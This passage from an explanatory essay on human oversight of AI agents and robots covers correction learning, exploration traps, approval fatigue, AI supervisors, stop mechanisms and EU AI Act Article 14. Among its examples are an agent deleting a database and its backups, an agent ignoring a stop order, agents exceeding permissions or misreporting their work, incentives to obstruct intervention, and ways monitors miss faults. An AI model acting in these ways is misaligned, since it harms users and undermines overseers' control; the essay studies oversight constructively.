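These were tiny worlds with only a few possible actions, and neither paper covers the methods that train today's large language models. But the papers show that an AI can learn different things from the same intervention, depending on its learning method. Before relying on corrections, a developer would need to know what an AI trained with their own method learns from them.

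A learning method can also be designed to learn from corrections. The Blocker's supervisors did this with a penalty, and RLIF, an earlier robot-learning method that *UniIntervene++* describes, treats each human takeover as a negative reward. The robot can then improve its score by giving the person less reason to intervene. If it could also make intervention harder, the same penalty would encourage it to do so. This kind of penalty is safer for a robot arm bolted to a bench, partly because the arm can't make intervention harder.

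### Traps that nobody can correct

The agents discussed so far have always had another chance. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that may not get one. These agents are certain to eventually act as well as possible in any environment whose rules a computer could simulate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that in a dangerous world, such an agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to do the things that could destroy it, which they regard as incapacitation.

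The argument goes as follows:

1. However often the agent has tried something, one more try might lead to the highest possible reward for ever.
2. The agent must perform well in every possible environment, including one where this is true, so it can never permanently stop trying anything.
3. Suppose it repeatedly gets the opportunity to do something that has at least a probability ε of destroying it. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

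If ε is 1%, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The proof assumes the agent isn't already in a world that gives it nearly the highest possible reward indefinitely, because an agent in such a world would have no reason to look for anything better.

Acting optimally in this sense does not protect an agent, because the standard measures only how well the agent acts from its current position. A robot at the bottom of a pit meets the standard if it does as well as anything could from there. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Because he never tried it, he did not meet this standard of optimality.

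A warehouse robot doesn't need to perform optimally in every conceivable universe, and an agent can sensibly stop exploring when the risk outweighs the likely gain. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon a disaster would happen. But it does rule out relying on exploration and later correction alone. A robot that explores widely enough will eventually try something that can't be undone, and a supervisor must stop that attempt.

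### Asking before acting

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it hands the decision to a mentor, who might be a human. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

They accept that a supervisor who can recognise every risky action should just block those actions, since this interferes less with the agent. But in complicated environments, a mentor may be much better at acting safely than at recognising danger. A cleaner, for example, may never have mixed two products because the job never called for it. If a robot started to mix them, the cleaner might not realise that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. A robot that had learned only from the cleaner's actions would never have seen them mixed. Asking for help therefore avoids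 one of the main weaknesses of action monitoring, which is that the person has to understand an unfamiliar action in time to stop it.

How often an agent has to ask is the subject of Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, each decision carries some chance of catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the chances of avoiding it at every step. The agent never learns how risky its own actions were. It learns only by asking what the mentor would do. To make anything of the answers, it needs *local generalisation*, the assumption that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. In symbols, using the mentor's advice for situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

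L × distance between x and x′,

where L is a fixed number. A large L means that small differences between situations can matter a great deal.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor about an ever smaller share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, all possible situations might lie along a line divided into many short stretches, where knowing the right action in one stretch doesn't help the agent choose in the next. If the agent asks too few questions, it has to guess in most of the stretches. If it makes 10,000 decisions, gets half of them wrong, and each wrong one carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1%.

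The second result is much better, but it requires the mentor to follow a policy from a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. There are also some technical conditions on how situations arise. The agent then follows whichever policy fits the mentor's answers best so far, and asks for help in two circumstances:

- It asks at random from time to time, which limits how many mistakes it makes.
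- It always asks if it is about to take an action that the mentor has never chosen in a similar situation, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

As the agent makes more decisions, its extra risk compared with the mentor falls to zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help.

This could take an extremely long time. If n numbers describe a situation and the agent has made T decisions, the guaranteed limit on the share of questions falls roughly as

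T^(−1/(4n + 2)).

With one number, halving the limit takes 64 times as many decisions. With ten numbers, it takes about four trillion times as many. Even a small camera image contains thousands of numbers. A real agent might do far better than this limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can perform a dangerous task safely, it may be better not to give that task to an AI. They leave open whether an agent that can't start over could also learn to do its job well when some actions are irreversible, while gradually asking for less help.

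### Corrections on real robots

Physical robots provide the best evidence that corrections can work. Luo's team, who trained the memory-card arm, compared two systems that learned from roughly the same number of human corrections. HG-DAgger learned to imitate the operator. The team's own system, HIL-SERL, used reinforcement learning, so it stored the corrections as examples but evaluated its policy by whether it completed the task.

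| Task | Training time in hours | Success by imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |

Luo and colleagues tested each task 100 times. HIL-SERL needed less help as training went on. The imitating program's share of time under human control didn't fall consistently, so its operator kept correcting it without making it steadily better. Because of the difference in learning method, HIL-SERL's success rate on the timing belt task was 98 percentage points higher.

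The operator can also help too much. Early in training, long takeovers that end in success can lead the program to overestimate the value of the situations it was in, which makes learning unstable. The team advises against frequent long takeovers, and found that the arm improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

Later systems apply the idea to larger models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions one called ConRFT. Its developers reported in 2025 that it succeeded 96.3% of the time, on average, on eight real tasks after 45 to 90 minutes of further training. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a model that learned from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. The model folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of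 the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These tasks are more varied than fitting one part into one slot. Corrections seem to have made failures rarer without eliminating them.

HIL-SERL has also become a standard baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks, including precise assembly and long sequences with soft objects. Each task starts with 20 human demonstrations, continues with live corrections, and ends with a test in which nobody intervenes. Rescuing the robot during that test would make its policy look better than it is.

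In most of these systems, a person watches the robot, decides when to step in, chooses the correction and hands back control. *UniIntervene++* gives those jobs to a second program that learns alongside the robot. This saves labour, but the person who remains as a backup would presumably have less to do and so less reason to pay attention.

### Why the workbench favours the observer

All of this work was done in settings where correction is unusually easy. Like the memory card task, the other tasks in Luo's experiments had a clear goal and a gentle controller. Each attempt typically took the arms 2 to 14 seconds, so the operator usually had time to react. The team could also choose camera positions for each task and add side cameras if the wrist camera missed something, which avoids much of the trouble observers have when they see only part of the scene.

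Mistakes were also easy to undo. A scripted movement or a person put the parts back after each attempt. The memory card counted as inserted just before the lock clicked shut, so that the card was easy to remove.

The arm also could not move the mouse, leave the room or affect whether anyone was watching. It could avoid correction only by doing the task better, so it could not learn the troublesome lessons in Langlois and Everitt's simulations.

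### Do corrections carry over?

Pong provides some of the strongest evidence that a correction can apply beyond the cases people saw. The Blocker learned from a person supervising one agent, but it also stopped every catastrophe by agents with different designs and learning methods, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden area. But the Blocker only had to recognise a paddle near the bottom of the screen, and the game looked the same whichever agent was playing.

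The robots also coped with surprises. Luo and colleagues moved the motherboard while the arm was inserting a memory card, bent the timing belt out of shape and forced grippers open mid-task. The robots adjusted, or picked up the part and tried again. These tests are weaker evidence than the 100-trial results because the team showed them on video without giving success rates. The researchers credit this robustness to the robots' own trial and error. The corrections may have helped mainly by getting the robots to the point where their own practice was useful.

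In Road Runner, however, the Blocker let through a new way of dying that happened in a part of the screen that looked different. To a person, it was obviously the same catastrophe as the old one. Robots face a similar risk. *Semantics-to-Contact* notes that earlier human-in-the-loop systems don't explicitly address visual robustness, meaning reliable performance when the scene looks different. An arm that has learned a task on a wooden bench under bright lights may fail on a steel bench in shadow, although the operator would see no relevant difference.

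Corrections seem to carry over reasonably well to situations that resemble the training cases in the features the AI has learned to use. The operator can't judge this resemblance just by looking, because the AI may use different features from the ones the operator notices. Varying the positions, lighting and objects during training should help, but only with the kinds of variation that somebody thinks to include.

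It is even harder to tell whether an AI applies a lesson when nobody is watching. Suppose a supervisor stops a robot every time it puts a pallet in front of a fire exit, until it no longer does so. The robot may have learned to keep fire exits clear, or only to keep them clear while the supervisor is in the room. More hours of supervision can't show which it learned, just as repeating the same tests can't show whether retraining has fixed an AI.

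## What makes watching actions a reliable safeguard?

If nobody can tell whether a robot has really learned to keep fire exits clear, somebody has to be able to catch it the next time it blocks one. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee an AI effectively only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power:* they can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it.
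- *Epistemic access:* they know enough about the situation to see the risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- *Self-control:* they can keep their attention on the job, make a decision and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions:* they want to reduce the risk.

Epistemic access covers the trace, sight and recognition steps of the five-step chain, and causal power covers stopping the action. Self-control and fitting intentions are easier to overlook because they don't appear in a system's technical design. A worker may see that a robot is damaging parts, understand why and have a stop button within reach, but let it run because their bonus depends on the day's output.

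On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for what happens. A company therefore can't fairly blame an observer whose stop button doesn't work. Sterz and colleagues drew the conditions from philosophy, psychology, law and computer science. They didn't measure how well overseers perform, so it remains unclear how much knowledge or attention an overseer needs.

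### Tests for each condition

Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions and describe how oversight falls short of them in practice. A warning sign may reach the observer late, or be split across several screens. People may put off an intervention because it is so expensive. A factory or laboratory could check for most of these problems before relying on an observer.

| What has to be true | How to test it |
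|---|---|
| Signs of a fault reach the observer in time | Stage a harmless fault and time how long it takes to show up |
| The observer notices and understands them | Plant faults without warning and count the ones the observer reports correctly |
| The observer can stop the machine | Press stop in the middle of a task and time the machine until it is still |
| The observer can stay attentive | Repeat the planted faults at the end of a long, quiet shift |
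| The observer is willing to step in | Find out what happened to the last person who stopped the machine for a false alarm |

The stop test needs a machine running under load, because a button that stops an idle arm may not stop one swinging a heavy part. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options". Their examples include broken stop buttons and workplaces that ignore the overseer's actions by default.

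A named person also has to take each test. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that neither of the two official overseers would take responsibility. Two observers who each independently miss 20% of faults would together miss only 4%. But if each assumes the other is watching, they could easily do worse than one person alone.

### Slower steps, smaller batches and spare copies

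Slowing a machine down gives people more time to intervene, but a company whose machines run at a quarter of the speed needs four to do the work of one. It is cheaper to slow the machine only where a mistake would be serious, such as when a robot arm comes near glass or people, but somebody has to know in advance where those places are.

Working in stages limits the damage from a mistake. If a laboratory robot has to treat 200 samples, it can treat ten and wait while a technician checks them. A mistake that would have ruined all 200 then ruins only ten, provided it shows in those ten. The check delays the work by perhaps half an hour.

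Experienced users of software agents already rely on small steps. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched the agent work. Many broke large jobs into pieces that they could test separately, which the researchers suspect is why they saw little need to watch.

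When the developers noticed a problem partway through, they couldn't reliably redirect the agent. One developer's agent stayed off track even when given the right information, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting is a reasonable fix for a program, but it works poorly for a robot that has already glued two parts together, because the parts stay glued. The interviews are also more than a year old, and agents now take on longer jobs, which may give developers fewer natural points to check the work.

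Making an action reversible helps when nobody stops it in time. A program can copy a file before changing it, and a laboratory can set aside half of each sample before the robot touches the rest. These copies and reserved samples use up storage and material, and they need to be out of the AI's reach. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted the backups.

Where no copy is possible, the machine can pause before an irreversible step and wait for a person to approve it. The person can take as long as they like, so reaction time no longer matters, but the safeguard then depends entirely on whether they read the request.

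### How often do people approve without reading?

Nobody seems to have measured directly how reliably people catch AI misbehaviour by watching its actions, but some recent figures come close. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so careful readers would also approve nearly all of them. To find out how people respond to a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and changed the text of one request per session to a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved.

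The testers refused only 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This drop looks like fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers weren't working on their own code, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with an automatic check.

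Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. This suggests that people read more carefully when the agent asks an occasional, substantial question. But a plan also gives people more to disagree about than a single command does, so more careful reading may not fully explain the higher rejection rate.

Some people switch off permission requests altogether. *Auto mode is now the default* also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began this way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

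*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether setting rules in advance works better than answering requests one by one. In the study, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. A model reviewed the actions for the third group.

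The people with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group. The groups differed in several ways, so Yan can't tell why this group approved more. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them.

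Forbidding an action outright means no one has to pay attention to it later, but people are understandably reluctant to do this before they know what they will need. Refusing a single request is also less decisive than it looks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studies how software practitioners make these decisions, describes a practitioner who refused several requests, then saw the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

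*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show how easily the user could recover from an action, and that irreversible actions should need an extra confirmation. This would at least save people's attention for the decisions that matter. But it requires reliable labels of which actions are irreversible, and the researcher who checked Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels often disagreed with them.

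### A clearer display and an independent measurement

Better displays might help people who do want to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent carried out tasks in a web browser and listed its steps as it went.

In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it guessed, and only half of those participants noticed.

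The researchers then tested three kinds of summary on finished tasks. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. But several people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method looked reasonable, and a flowchart encourages people to judge an answer that way.

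In the last study, the new display combined the list of requirements with links to the evidence. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. With the new display, they took 230 seconds on average to correctly reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The study is too small to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy, but the extra confidence in wrong answers is worrying.

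Part of the trouble was that the new display relied on the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the display showed a green tick. A participant in the opening study similarly believed the agent's log of a food order, which listed three items when the shopping basket contained two.

A sensor that the AI doesn't control avoids this problem by measuring the result directly. In a warehouse, it could be a scale under a bin or a camera that the robot can't move or switch off. The readings should go to a recorder that the AI can't alter. Somebody has to buy, calibrate and maintain the equipment, and each new sensor can raise false alarms. A sensor also detects only what it measures, so a scale would show that a box was missing but not that someone's medicine was in the wrong box.

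### Keeping the observer alert

Planted faults make real ones easier to catch, since people look harder for things they see fairly often. At airports, security software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Software could similarly show a robot's supervisor a short recording of a dropped part.

Planted faults can also be used to estimate how often the observer misses a fault. Someone who misses one in ten has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, so a perfect score on 30 is fairly good evidence that their miss rate is below 10%. Similar evidence for a rate below 1% requires a perfect score on about 300. Each planted fault takes up the observer's time, and the observer may dismiss a real fault as another test. The score is also a poor guide to how well the observer catches real faults that differ from the planted ones, including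 kinds that nobody thought to plant.

The number of machines per observer matters as well. If a person takes c seconds to check one machine and looks at n machines in turn, a fault may wait up to nc seconds before they notice it. Let r be the time they need to decide and act, and W the intervention window. They can protect every machine only if

n < (W − r) ÷ c.

If a person has a window of 120 seconds, needs 15 seconds to decide and act, and spends 20 seconds on each check, they can watch at most five machines. Alarms could replace some of these checks, but then two machines may need attention at once. If each machine needs attention 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two out of five need it together about 0.1% of the time. With 50 machines, this rises to about 9%.

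Hiring more observers is expensive, and giving each person fewer machines can make the work duller. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a vehicle fleet so uneventful to supervise that a normal person's mind wanders, which takes away their self-control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore stresses stimulating work and autonomy for overseers. This fits the older evidence on automation complacency, but planted faults have the advantage that a manager can see from the results whether they are working.

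### Can another AI do the watching?

In Anthropic's study, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. The human testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it caught. The commands that the software missed were also harder for people to catch, so adding a human check would have helped very little.

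*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI supervisors just before an agent did something irreversible. The agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in a simulated back office for an online shop. Before each refund, cancellation, email or stock change, and before the agent declared the job finished, the supervisor saw everything in the run so far. It could let the action go ahead or, only once per run, replace it with another. It didn't know whether the run would end in failure.

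Canale and Soulis scored each intervention by returning to the point just before it and letting the agent continue five times from the supervisor's change and five times from its own original action. The difference between the two success rates is the gain from the intervention, which excludes mistakes the agent would have recovered from anyway.

Five models supervised the same 87 recorded runs. In 62 of them the agent had failed, and in 25 it had succeeded.

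| Supervisor | Stepped in on failing runs (of 62) | Gain in success on failing runs, in percentage points | False alarms (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 | 3 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run and left most of the successful ones alone, which is much better than the human testers did with dangerous commands. But the tasks were very different, and no people took part in this experiment. Most of the successful runs came from a stronger agent than the failing ones, so a supervisor might have recognised the agent's style instead of the mistake. Canale and Soulis checked for this by adding successful runs from the weaker agents, and found no sign of it.

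Choosing a good correction was harder than deciding to step in. GPT-6.1 Sol often intervened early and made the agent read a document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. When Canale and Soulis told the same model that a run had failed and let it choose any step to change, its gain rose from 30.6 to 45.2 points. The other three models tested in both roles showed no reliable difference. A model that explains past failures well may therefore not be a good live supervisor.

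If the only goal is to prevent harm, the supervisor could halt the run, which is simpler than correcting it. But this would also halt good runs that set off a false alarm. False alarms did almost no damage in the simulation, where the agent usually finished the job anyway. On a production line, even one unnecessary stop can be expensive.

The experiment covers honest mistakes, not an agent trying to get past its supervisor. It also doesn't show how far different supervisors share blind spots. In a related test, 13 models tried to repair the 62 failures with hindsight, and there were five that none of them could repair, so a second AI supervisor would not have helped with those. AI supervision seems well worth having at pauses that people would otherwise click through, but someone still has to measure what it misses.

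### A stop that doesn't depend on the AI

The stop mechanism should be separate from the channel that carries instructions, because an agent can ignore a typed order to stop, as the one deleting emails did. On a robot, an emergency stop can act on the brakes and the power supply without going through the AI. For a software agent, another system can cut its network connection or cancel its passwords.

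A separate stop needs regular testing and will sometimes ruin good work. It also has to leave the machine in a safe condition. A robot arm can often freeze, but a car can't safely stop in the fast lane, and a chemical reaction may overheat if the cooling stops with everything else. Engineers can deal with many such cases by designing a controlled shutdown in advance.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that a kill switch triggered by certain events requires people to specify those events in advance, which they often can't do for an agent in new situations. Rolling back an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and after an irreversible action there may not be one. The objection to kill switches is strongest for automatic ones, because a person with a manual switch can respond to something nobody predicted, but only if they notice it.

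Another way to contain an agent is to restrict what it can reach from the start. For software, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated space where the agent can't take dangerous actions. It calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new ability needs its own configuration. A cage around a factory robot involves a similar trade-off.

### What the law requires

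The main legal duty of this kind is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Developers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated systems;
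- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This list matches epistemic access and causal power quite closely. Its warning about over-reliance touches on self-control, but a warning does little to help someone who is tired at the end of a long shift.

The duties don't apply yet because, in 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as decisions about access to education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products subject to certain EU safety laws. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that an AI agent isn't necessarily a high-risk system under the Act.

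Its main criticism is that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and are technically able to halt or reverse it. The incidents of 2026 show that both assumptions can fail for software agents. The assumptions are more likely to hold for a slow machine with a separate power switch.

*Regulating AI Agents* also finds a gap between designing oversight and carrying it out. The developer must build in oversight measures or specify them for the organisation that uses the system. That organisation must assign competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system according to the instructions, and suspend it if certain risks arise. But according to the paper, the Act doesn't clearly require the organisation to carry out the developer's more complex measures. A company could therefore buy a robot with an excellent oversight system and use that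 system badly, for example by having one tired employee watch 50 screens.

### A factory robot, a car and a laboratory

The benefit of each of these measures depends on which condition is weakest. The table applies the four conditions to a robot that welds parts inside a cage, a self-driving car with a human supervisor in the driver's seat, and a laboratory where an AI designs experiments and robots carry them out. The ratings are judgements about a typical case, not measurements.

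| Condition | Caged factory robot | Car on a public road | AI-run laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Strong: a separate stop, and a gate that halts the robot when it opens | Fair: working brakes, but only seconds to use them | Strong: people can pause between rounds |
| Epistemic access | Good: the robot repeats a known movement | Good: the supervisor can see the road | Poor: dangerous and harmless trays look alike |
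| Self-control | Less important, because the cage works without it | Poor after many quiet hours | Fair: there is time for breaks |
| Fitting intentions | Weak if a stop costs the worker money or blame | Strong: the supervisor's own life is at risk | Fair: a stop may waste an expensive round |
| Likely to fail first | Fitting intentions | Self-control | Epistemic access |

The factory robot is the easiest case. It does one job in a space that people can't enter while it runs, so nobody has to react quickly to prevent an injury. The protection fails when someone has a reason to defeat it, for example by taping down the gate switch to clear a jam without stopping production. A rule that nobody loses pay for stopping the line would help more than extra cameras. The robot can still produce weak welds that look sound, so somebody has to test the parts to find them.

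A supervisor in the car has a clear view and a strong personal interest in avoiding a crash, but may not be looking when it matters, as in Tempe. A camera that monitors the supervisor's gaze would help, as would emergency braking independent of the driving software. Planted faults are harder to use, since nobody can safely stage a real hazard on a public road. If the supervisor moves to a control room and watches several cars, causal power may become the weakest condition, because any connection delay uses up part of the few seconds available to intervene.

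The laboratory has far more time, but slowing the robots down would achieve little, because watching the trays for longer wouldn't reveal what an experiment was for. A pause between rounds would help if an independent chemist used it to examine the designs, with software to pick out the unusual ones. The laboratory could also keep certain ingredients in a store that the robots can't open. This would rule out some useful research, but it would work even if nobody understood the experiment.
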